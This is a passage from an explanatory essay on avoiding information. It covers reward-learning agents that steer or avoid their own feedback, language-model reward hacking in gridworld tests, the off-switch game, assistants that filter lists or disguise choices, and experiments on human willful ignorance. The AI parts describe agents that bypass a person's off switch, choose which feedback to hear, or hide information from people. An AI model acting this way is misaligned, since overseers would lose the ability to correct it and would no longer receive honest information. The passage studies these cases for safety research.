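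When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them for the same reason as the sophisticated agent in Cake or Death. By its own measure, taking the money scores 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move). By the doctor objective, it scores -0.1, because the agent achieves nothing and loses 0.1 for the move. Anyone who looked only at the agent's own score would think it was doing better than the counterfactual agent, which collects the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

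When all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The father is closer, so the standard agent asks him and saves two moves, worth 0.2. Scored by the mother's answer, the agent gets 9.7 if both parents would say "banker", 0.7 if both would say "doctor", and -0.3 in the other two cases, where it collects the wrong item. These four scores average 2.45, which is less than half of the agent's apparent value.

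That last result depends on treating the mother as the authority, which the simulation does not justify. If the father's answer had been correct, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 and the counterfactual agent, which listens to the mother, would have done worse. The simulation shows that the standard agent chooses its source by distance, regardless of which parent is right. When the parents always agree, both agents ask the father because he is closer.

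### What a small world can show

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) defend such simple environments because they make learning easy and leave few other explanations for a failure. They regard these environments as minimal safety checks, since a method that fails in a tiny world is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is safe. Leike and colleagues left reward learning out of their own set because they found it harder to specify in a grid.

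The parent simulation solves that difficulty by settling in advance most of what makes reward learning hard. The parents never hesitate, misunderstand the question or change their minds, and the designers decide exactly how each answer changes the objective. A reader can work out every score in the table by hand. The simulation adds evidence that an ordinary learning method finds these policies without being programmed to avoid or seek out questions. Repeating the learning 1,000 times makes that result more reliable, but doesn't show how often real agents have learning processes like this one.

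With more complicated agents, it can also be hard to tell why a score is high or low. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of the 2017 environments without explaining the objectives. One environment has a square where the agent may be shut down, and the designers don't want it to avoid that risk. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score of 41.27, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. When it was shut down, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

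Missing instructions can make a model look worse than it is. In a boat race where the agent should complete laps, a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored -9.06 on the hidden measure of progress. When Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, its score rose to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told. A language model that walked past both parents and took the money might likewise not have realized that it could ask them. To show that it was avoiding the answer, researchers would have to check that it understood what asking would do and that it asked when the answer would make its task easier.

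Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the rewards in some of these environments. The rewards rose, but performance on the hidden safety measure did not improve and sometimes got worse. They attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they discovered a safer one. The agent that avoids both parents, however, has already found the best policy by its own measure, so further exploration would give it no reason to ask them.

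## What happens when the agent learns from a person who shares its goal?

The child who could choose which parent to ask was also choosing its own objective. This can't happen in an assistance game, a model in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. The assistant can discover what she wants but can't change it, so its learning process is uninfluenceable and it has no reason to avoid evidence about its goal. But the person and the assistant both make decisions, so the assistant might learn from her answer and still not obey it, or it might withhold free information from her.

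### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose utility for the person is U. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch, or switch itself off for a utility of 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants what is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution for U.

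In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anything from -40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking's utility then averages 30. Otherwise she refuses and the utility is 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, because in 40% of cases her refusal prevents an average loss of 20.

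Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a rational person, meaning one who approves the action exactly when U is at least 0. The gain from deferring, compared with the robot's best alternative, is:

> The smaller of [ P(U > 0) × average U when U > 0 ] and [ P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0 ]

The first quantity is the gain over switching itself off, and the second is the gain over acting at once. Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem on the value of information, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive or negative. If lightning operated the switch instead, the robot would learn nothing by waiting, and the better of acting and switching itself off would be at least as good as waiting.

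### Does deference end when the robot has learned enough?

The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose Rob now thinks the booking is worth anything from -10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking gains only 0.5. If the range is -1 to 99, the gain falls to 0.005, and Rob would book without asking if being asked made Alice worse off by even 0.01. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, because once the robot has learned all it can about what people want, pressing the switch teaches it nothing more.

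Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the person at the switch the robot's only source of information about the objective. If a robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

One reply is that a robot that has learned its goal correctly will act well without supervision. If the person is also rational, certainty only makes the robot indifferent to the off switch, since she would never stop a good action. But real people make mistakes, and a robot that is certain of U has an incentive to prevent them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

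They also point out that a robot could know exactly what a person values and still lack facts that she has. If Alice has heard that the hotel is closing for repairs, her refusal is useful to Rob no matter how well it knows her tastes. This seems the better reply, because it gives a robot a reason to consult people even after it has finished learning their values. But the reply only works while people know relevant things that the robot doesn't, and that may become less common as AI systems gain better access to information.

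### Hearing an answer and obeying it

A robot can value a person's answer without being willing to obey it. Neth considers a noisy connection that turns Alice's "yes" into "no", or the reverse, with probability e. When the booking is worth between -40 and 60, obeying whatever Rob hears is worth 18 − 26e, which is better than booking at once if e is below about 31%. When the range is -10 to 90, obeying is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is worse than booking at once if e is above about 1.2%.

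Suppose the error rate is 5% in the second case. If Rob hears "no", there is still about a 32% chance that it misheard. The booking is worth 45 on average if Alice approves of it and -5 if she doesn't, so its expected utility is still about 11. Rob will therefore book the hotel whatever it hears, which means Alice no longer has a working off switch. This is consistent with Good's theorem, since listening hasn't lowered Rob's expected utility.

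Neth also doubts that AI agents will always want to learn. Some might follow a cautious rule like the urn bettor's. Others might distrust their own updating, because exact conditionalization is too hard to compute in general and a real agent could at best approximate it. Slight distrust should matter little when asking gains 8, but it could easily outweigh a gain of 0.005. Neth's two objections are therefore strongest for robots that are already nearly certain.

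Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a formula for a person who sometimes errs. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

> Gain from deferring = σ² × (average rate at which her chance of approving rises with U) − |μ| × P(she overrides the robot's best guess)

The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person's overrides were random. The other term is the robot's uncertainty multiplied by a measure of how well her decisions track U. The result is negative when the robot is fairly sure and she is unreliable.

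Designers might try to keep the robot obedient by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The added uncertainty gives the robot more reason to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too uncertain to be useful. The person may be uncertain too. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who can't rank two options, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind. Their "yes" or "no" might not reveal the sign of U, since there would be no single U.

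### What if the robot's model of people is wrong?

Ryan Carey objected in 2018 that the argument for deference may fail if the designers misspecify the robot's model. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues describe Carey's work as relaxing the assumption that the person and the AI have exactly the same payoffs. An error in the reward function would break that assumption even if everyone intended the payoffs to match.

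Suppose Rob's designers forget that some people hate large hotels, so Rob thinks the booking's utility must lie between 0 and 80. It gives no probability to a negative value, so it expects to gain nothing by asking. If Alice volunteers a "no", Rob can only explain it as a mistake, because conditionalization never raises a probability of zero. It books the hotel, which is worth -30 to her, and further refusals would not help. Rob is trying to satisfy Alice's wishes, but it is certain that they fall within a set of possibilities that leaves out the real ones.

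Designers could give some probability to a much wider range of wishes, so that a refusal could at least change the robot's opinion. That would help in this example, but designers cannot list every way in which their model might be wrong. They could also make the robot perform well for many possible kinds of human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this, but left it and the effects of misspecification to future work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the case for deference only if the agent has well-founded uncertainty about its objective and a correct model of the people it learns from. These conditions are demanding because the off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake.

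### Would a perfectly aligned assistant hide things?

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption and ask whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever reduce what she can see.

They call an assistant's action observation interference if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had it could reproduce the other by adding noise, without knowing the true state. For example, a full list of software is more informative than the same list with random entries missing, because anyone with the full list could delete entries at random.

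An assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't know never needs to interfere with the person's evidence if both act optimally. Emmons and colleagues give the example of an assistant installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed, or do nothing for 0. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of -0.5, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the expected value rises to 0.5. A good assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas earlier work found that training AI systems on human ratings can reward them for hiding error messages.

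The result changes if the assistant has private knowledge. Suppose the person asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, but only the assistant can tell which are compatible with her other software. Its only way to influence her choice is to remove entries from the list. There are 10 possible versions, so it has 1,024 ways to filter the list, and only one leaves everything in. Her reward is 1 if she installs a compatible version and 0 otherwise.

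The best assistant removes every incompatible version. If one of four available versions is compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list would succeed a quarter of the time, but she always succeeds with the filtered list. Every optimal pair of policies in this example requires interference, even though the assistant shares her goal exactly and she makes no mistakes.

If the assistant could tell her which versions work, it would not need to filter the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, there is always a best solution without interference. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

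### Judging the whole policy

The person does better with the filtered list even though it has fewer entries. Emmons and colleagues reconcile this apparent counterexample with Good's theorem by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. If she knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer that every remaining version is compatible, which she could not have learned from the full list.

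They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere in this broader sense. They argue that if an optimal assistant were withholding information, it could switch to a more informative policy with the same effects on the world. The person could then add the noise back herself and choose as she did before, so the pair would lose nothing. This extends Savage's point that a person is free to ignore an observation.

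To interpret the list correctly, she has to know how the assistant decides what to remove. More generally, a person who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can form calibrated beliefs, meaning that things she thinks are 70% likely are true 70% of the time. She can also do this if she doesn't know the policy but has accurate probabilities for the possible policies. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, she needs to know how it does so.

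Someone who takes the filtered list at face value will still install a compatible version, but she may wrongly conclude that the other versions are unavailable. This is harmless now but could hurt her later if she replaces the software that conflicts with them. An observer who sees only the shortened list cannot tell whether the assistant removed incompatible versions or ones it had some other reason to hide.

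The broader definition also has odd consequences. If an assistant knows that a door is locked and could show the person this by trying the handle, without changing anything else, then not trying the handle counts as interference. Nobody would ordinarily say the assistant was hiding the fact that the door is locked, so the definition is more useful for proving theorems than for deciding whether to blame an assistant.

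### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

Reasoning about whole policies makes the theorem hold again only if the person follows her part of the best joint policy. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which she instead takes the best immediate option.

A person is choosing between two computers on a shared cluster. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. Her assistant knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her. When both computers on offer are CPU machines, the assistant can make one look like a GPU machine and see which she picks.

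In their version, getting what she prefers is worth 1 in the first choice and 10 in the later one. Suppose her two preferences are independent and each is equally likely to go either way. If the assistant shows her the real options, she picks her favourite processor and gets 1. The assistant then has to guess about GPUs, for an average of 5, which makes 6 in total. If it disguises the options, she gets her favourite processor only half the time, but the assistant learns what to choose later, so the average total is 10.5.

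She could achieve the same total without disguise by using her choice as a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers GPUs and the second if she doesn't. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she and the assistant would have to agree on the code in advance and she would have to ignore her immediate preference. If she doesn't use such a code, the best assistant interferes even when we judge its whole policy.

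The disguise could still work even if the person knew about it. If the display is sometimes genuine, a person who prefers GPUs should still pick the computer that appears to have them, because she has no better information when the display is false. The assistant would then learn her actual preference from the false display, but it would leave her worse off in the first choice.

The obvious alternative is to ask her. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the two can message each other freely, they can do equally well without any interference or special code. They reply that asking about every decision would be tiresome. That is a good reason to limit questions, but one question about GPUs would be enough here and would burden her much less than a disguised choice. The example works best as a warning about assistants that learn from people's choices and have no convenient way to ask.

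### Sparing an error-prone person

An assistant may also withhold information to help a person avoid mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model of choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she becomes more likely to choose the best option. She makes most of her mistakes when the options seem close in value.

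Suppose she has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which reveals the exact values, or a short summary that reveals only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

With β equal to 1, these are the expected utilities:

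> With the summary: 4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93
>
> With the manual: ½ × [ 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) ] + ½ × [ e / (e + 1) ] ≈ 3.86

When the manual reveals that the better setting is worth only 1, she picks the wrong setting about 27% of the time, compared with less than 2% after reading the summary. The manual makes her more careful when 7 is at stake, but she was already careful enough. The summary is therefore better, although by less than 2%.

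The result reverses if the same person is less reliable:

| β | Expected utility with the summary | Expected utility with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

When β is low, she makes many mistakes whichever text she reads, so alerting her to the cases where 7 is at stake is more valuable. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision of this kind, more information does no harm when β is close enough to 0. When β is large, withholding extra information can help if it concerns only how much better the best option is, but the advantage becomes very small because she hardly ever makes a mistake.

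Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that the manual is more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include its length or difficulty. The harm comes entirely from the assumption that people are careless when they know that little is at stake. That seems plausible for some choices, but whether the summary is better depends on how people actually make mistakes, which they did not test on human subjects. Whole-policy reasoning does not remove this motive either, because the person cannot decide to ignore the extra detail and choose as she would have after reading the summary.

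### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding options both conveys and destroys information. There are five products, each with two scores drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a product's utility is the sum of its scores. The person sees only the first score for each product. The assistant sees the second score for some or all of them, and can hide products to keep the person from choosing them. It hides the products with the lowest second scores, treating any it can't see as 0.5.

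The experiment used 30,000 trials for each setting. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left her only one to choose. As she became more reliable, hiding products did more harm because it stopped her from using her own scores. An assistant with no private scores did worse with every product it hid, and having more private scores gave an assistant reason to hide more.

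If the person always picks the visible product with the highest score on her side, we can work out the average utilities exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees none of its scores | Assistant sees all of its scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Even when the assistant has all its scores, it should hide only two or three products. If it could tell her its scores instead, she could pick the product with the highest total and get an average of 1.48. Hiding is useful here mainly because the assistant can't tell her its scores, and it works less well than telling her would. The game was built to contain these effects, so the simulation confirms their direction but doesn't show how often real assistants face the same trade-off.

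### The File Deletion Game

An assistant with private knowledge can also inform a person by choosing when to ask her. Garber and colleagues show this with a version of the off-switch game in which a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job was written for 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

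| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for permission. On version 1.0, running the code is worth -1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The pair get -1 in one of the four cases, 5 in another and 0 in the other two, for an average of 1.

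Even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goal, the assistant can do better by asking her only when the code is modern and running legacy code without asking. When asked, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The possible payoffs are 3 and -1 for legacy code and 0 and 5 for modern code, which average 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well.

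Under this policy, when she has version 2.0 and the code is legacy, the assistant runs it and gets -1, although she would have refused if she had known the code was legacy. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without losing any expected payoff. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant knows. But if the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to ask her.

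### Why a better-informed person may be asked less often

One might expect an assistant to defer more often as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with a second version of the game, which has three equally likely systems and two types of code:

| Her system | Running type A code | Running type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | -5 |
| Version 1.1 | -2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

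Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. The assistant does best by always waiting. She agrees if the digit is 2 and refuses if it is 1, because the four possible payoffs for 1 add up to -3. The average payoff is 1.

Now suppose she can see the full number. If the assistant still always waits, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two, for an average of 7/6. But she would do better to refuse only when she has version 1.0 and the code is type B, the combination whose payoff is -5. To do that, she needs to know the type of code, which the assistant can tell her by waiting only for type B and running type A without asking. This raises the average to 4/3.

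This signal would have been less useful if she had known only the first digit of the version number, because on hearing that the code was type B, she could not have told whether it meant a loss of 5 (version 1.0) or a gain of 3 (version 1.1). Knowing the second digit makes the signal worth sending to her, and the assistant can send it only by not asking her about type A.

Her information still has positive value, since the pair's average rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that when both sides play optimally, better information for either of them never lowers their expected payoff. But it can change how often the assistant defers, and they found cases in which an assistant defers less after losing information or after gaining one more message it can send. If a payoff function leaves out some of what people care about, such as their wish to stay in control, a higher payoff may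 be a poor reason to accept less deference.

The payoff guarantee fails if the person doesn't realize that being asked is itself evidence. Garber and colleagues consider someone who decides from her own observation alone and infers nothing from the assistant's choice to wait. More information can then lead her to approve an action in exactly the cases where the assistant was relying on her to refuse. An assistant that could choose what she sees might therefore prefer to show her less. As with the filtered list, she has to understand the assistant's policy to get the full benefit of free information.

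### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The optimal policies above assume that the person and the assistant have already worked out how to cooperate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how the two could learn to cooperate over repeated rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Her actions both affect the reward and signal her preference, so the two have to develop a shared understanding of what the actions mean as they play.

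Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods that come to earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T to the power of 3/4, so playing 16 times as many rounds halves the average shortfall per round. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce a new policy for the assistant, the total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of T, so 4 times as many rounds halve the average.

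No efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This holds even when the person's actions do nothing but send signals. If she has k signals, the assistant can use at most k different responses, so the pair must find the k responses that together satisfy as many of her possible preferences as they can. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. Sharing a goal therefore does not make it easy to find the best way to pursue it, though this limit concerns the worst case and many actual games may be easier.

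The methods also assume that the assistant sees the reward after each round, as if the housekeeping machine could measure exactly how pleased the couple were. This assumption removes much of the difficulty of learning what people want. In this model the assistant has no private information, so it has no reason to filter a list or to signal by choosing when to ask. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave to future work games in which both sides have private information.

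The guarantee holds even if the person's preferences change from round to round, provided the sequence is fixed before play begins. It fails if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Suppose there are ten possible preferences and nine signals, and the pair score 1 whenever the assistant identifies the current preference. With hindsight, they could have given a separate signal to each of the nine most common preferences and succeeded at least 90% of the time. But they have to choose their policies separately while they are learning, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the adversary can always find a preference that the assistant has at most an even chance of identifying. However long they play, the pair then succeed at most half the time on average, which is below even 63% of what they could have achieved.

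This adversary is much more hostile than an ordinary person whose tastes change as she uses an assistant. The result shows that the guarantee does not hold for every kind of preference change, but it leaves open whether learning would fail with milder changes. It also does not cover an assistant that changes her preferences to make them easier to satisfy, because in this model the adversary chooses the preferences and the assistant gains nothing from the choice.

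## Why do people avoid information about what they ought to do?

People may avoid free information about what they ought to do because they don't trust themselves to act well on it, because they expect the news to be painful, or because not knowing gives them an excuse to be selfish. Economists have modeled all these motives, and each model drops an assumption of Good's theorem. Experiments show that people often decline such information, though much of their ignorance seems to come from inattention.

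### Keeping information from a later self

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, study a person whose preferences change over time. She can consume something that may harm her later, and she can find out for free how harmful it is. They show that if she can't commit in advance to what she will consume and learn, she may stop learning before she knows the extent of the harm.

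Suppose a woman is invited to a party next week. Drinking there would give her pleasure worth 4, but it has a 0.85 probability of causing a later harm of 10. Today she counts the harm in full, so drinking is worth 4 − 8.5 = −4.5 and she wants to abstain. At the party she will count the later harm at only half its value. Drinking will then seem worth 4 − 4.25 = −0.25, so she will still abstain, but only just.

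She can also take a free test beforehand that shows how susceptible she is:

| Test result | Chance of this result | Probability of harm | Value of drinking as it seems at the party | What she does | Value as she sees it today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 0.85 | −0.25 | Abstains | 0 |
| Less susceptible | 0.375 | 0.6 | 1 | Drinks | −2 |
| More susceptible | 0.625 | 1 | −1 | Abstains | 0 |

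The test has an expected value of −0.75 by her present standards, so she should refuse it. Good news would tempt her to drink, even though drinking still wouldn't be sensible.

This example drops the assumption of dynamic consistency. Today she wants to drink at the party only if the probability of harm is below 0.4, but once there she will drink if it is below 0.8. Ramsey's argument for the value of evidence needed the curve of expected utility against probability to bend upward everywhere. Her curve doesn't, because her expected utility as she sees it today falls from 4 to −4 as the probability of harm rises from 0 to 0.8, then jumps to 0 when she abstains. The test can lower the probability from above 0.8, where she would abstain, to between 0.4 and 0.8, where she will drink against her earlier judgment.

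A perfect test, by contrast, would be worth 0.6, because 15% of the time it would show that drinking was harmless, and she would then gain 4. She therefore has reason to refuse weak evidence and accept strong evidence on the same question.

Her later self would have liked the weak test, which is worth 0.375 by the standards she will have at the party. Carrillo and Mariotti model a series of selves who each decide whether to continue learning. They prove that whenever strategic ignorance occurs in equilibrium, all the selves are better off than with complete learning.

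A similar problem can arise with information about one's own ability. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, apply this reasoning to people with imperfect willpower, for whom self-confidence can be useful. Suppose a student's thesis will take effort worth 3 and bring a benefit of 10 if it succeeds, which she thinks is 70% likely. When she has to do the work, she will give the benefit only half its weight, but the expected benefit will then be 3.5, still more than 3, so she will do it. Today she gives the benefit its full weight, so she values the prospect at 7 minus 3, or 4. Now suppose an honest assessment would move her confidence to either 50% or 90%, with equal chances. At 50% she would give up and get 0, and at 90% she would do the work and expect 6. The average is 3, so the assessment would leave her worse off by 1.

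People can also avoid information to indulge themselves. In the model in *Strategic self-ignorance*, people who give too much weight to the present avoid learning about future harm because they would feel guilty if they knew. In an experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of participants chose to ignore free information about calories, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. These diners avoided the calorie count so that they could enjoy the meal, but an observer who saw only the refusal couldn't distinguish their motive from that of the woman with the party invitation, who avoids the test so that she won't drink.

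### When a belief is painful or pleasant in itself

If people care about their beliefs as well as what happens to them, as Savage's patient did, evidence isn't free in the sense Good's theorem requires. In *Health Anxiety and Patient Behavior*, Kőszegi (2003) modelled patients who avoid doctors because they are anxious about what they might learn.

Suppose someone has a 50% chance of having a disease. Her dread has a utility of −10 if she is certain she has it, 0 if she is certain she doesn't, and −3 while she is uncertain. If she took a test, her average utility would be −5, so she should refuse it unless the result would improve her other decisions by more than 2. If uncertainty had a utility of −7 instead, she would want the test even if she could do nothing with the result. Anxiety can therefore make people avoid useful information or seek useless information, depending on how dread rises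 with the probability of bad news.

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) also drops conditionalization. In its model, people hold whatever beliefs make them best off on average, counting both the pleasure of looking forward to good things and the harm from decisions based on false beliefs. Some optimism is worthwhile because a slight error usually changes decisions very little, while the pleasure begins at once. This makes evidence that would correct the error less welcome.

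Huntington disease, an inherited disorder that shortens life, is a real example. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test can show whether they did before any symptoms appear. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that few people at risk take the test. Those who don't are optimistic about their chances and make decisions about children, savings and work as if they didn't have the disease. People who know they have it decide quite differently, so the test result would apparently be useful.

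These models explain why people refuse information by assuming that they feel dread, which researchers can't observe directly. But the models also make predictions that researchers can check, such as how untested people will plan their lives.

### The moral wiggle room game

Most experiments on moral information descend from one by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. A participant chooses between two payments for herself and an anonymous recipient. She knows that option A pays her $6 and option B pays her $5, but she doesn't know which of two equally likely cases applies:

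| | Their interests conflict | Their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the recipient | $6 for her, $5 for the recipient |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the recipient | $5 for her, $1 for the recipient |

A participant can click a button to find out for free whether her interests conflict with the recipient's. In a separate version, participants know from the start that they do. Someone who would choose B in that version should want to click, because she can then give up a dollar only when it helps the recipient. If she always clicks and chooses this way, she gets $5.50 on average and the recipient gets $5. If she takes A without clicking, she gets $6 and the recipient gets $3 on average.

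*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of participants in the original experiment chose without looking, which was surprising given how many people had been generous when they knew the payoffs. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people in the full-information version behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or others.

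The participants were anonymous, so perhaps they weren't mainly worried about appearing unfair to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in another paper called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions and confirmed the findings. If people still wanted to protect an image, it was probably their self-image.

### How can chosen ignorance be an excuse?

Grossman and van der Weele's 2017 model explains how a participant who chooses not to look can think better of herself than if she had looked and then taken the money, even though she knows she avoided the information. In the model, people don't know exactly how generous they are, and they learn about it from their own choices. A choice does more harm to their self-image when a larger share of the people who make it are selfish.

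In a simplified version of this idea, some people are selfish and don't mind knowing it. Ordinary people also want to keep the money, but becoming certain that they were selfish would be as bad for them as losing $1.50, and suspecting it would be proportionally less bad. If an ordinary person knows there is a conflict, taking the $6 would make her certain she was selfish, because only selfish people take the larger payment in that situation. The $6 would then be worth only $4.50 to her, so she takes the $5.

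If she doesn't yet know, looking is worth 5.5, the average of 5 and 6. Suppose one-fifth of the people who don't look are selfish. If she doesn't look, she infers that she has a 20% chance of being selfish. That lowers her payoff by only 0.3, so taking $6 without looking is worth 5.7. The excuse works as long as fewer than a third of the people who use it are selfish. If half were, the loss would be 0.75 and she would do better to look.

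This model also violates the assumption that the evidence is free, since taking the $6 is worth less to her once she knows what it does to the recipient. It also resembles Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, in that the choice doesn't make her selfish, but she treats it as a sign of what she is like and picks the option that gives her better news about herself.

The model predicts that moderately generous people are the most likely to use the excuse, because very generous people want to know how to help and very selfish people don't need an excuse. An experiment in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Some participants were generous when told the payoffs but selfish when they could avoid learning them. On a separate measure of concern for others, they scored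 between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish.

### What a meta-analysis found

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments based on this game. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. The option to stay ignorant reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points compared with giving people the information.

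*Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two members of the team, explains the results from 22 studies. When participants knew the consequences from the start, 55% chose the altruistic option, compared with 39% when they could avoid finding out. Participants who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic option than those who were given the information without asking.

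That gap lets us estimate what the avoiders would have done if someone had told them. If 60% of people look and 62% of those are generous, they make up about 37% of all participants. But 55% of participants are generous when told, so the remaining 18% of participants must be among those who didn't look. Assuming that choosing to look doesn't itself make people kinder, about 45% of the avoiders would have been generous if they had known. If nobody who stays ignorant gives up the dollar, overall generosity should fall to about 37%, which is close to the observed 39%.

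The researchers also take the 7-point gap as evidence that people had a motive for not looking. They accept that some may have missed the button by accident, but argue that if confusion, laziness or indifference were the only causes, those who looked would have behaved like everyone else. They conclude that people stay ignorant at least partly to protect themselves from their own judgment.

The argument is convincing about confusion, provided that generous and selfish people are equally likely to be confused, but it is less convincing about indifference. A thoroughly selfish person will take the $6 whatever she learns, so Good's theorem gives her no reason to click. If such people often don't bother, those who do click will be more generous than average even if nobody wanted an excuse.

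Indifference alone can't explain why generosity falls, since indifferent people would have been selfish anyway, but indifference and inattention together can. Suppose 32% of participants overlook the button, whether they are generous or selfish, and a quarter of the remaining selfish participants skip it because they don't care. Then 40% stay ignorant, 62% of those who look are generous, and overall generosity falls to 37%. These figures are close to the meta-analysis's main results, even though nobody in the example avoids the information to have an excuse for being selfish.

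The selfish choices of people who don't look are no better as evidence that they want an excuse. As tho Pesch and colleagues point out, someone who remains ignorant has no plausible reason to take the lower payment. Either option gives the recipient $3 on average, so even a very generous person who had overlooked the button should take the $6. To find out how many people want an excuse, researchers need to study situations in which an excuse would be useless.

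### Excuse or inattention?

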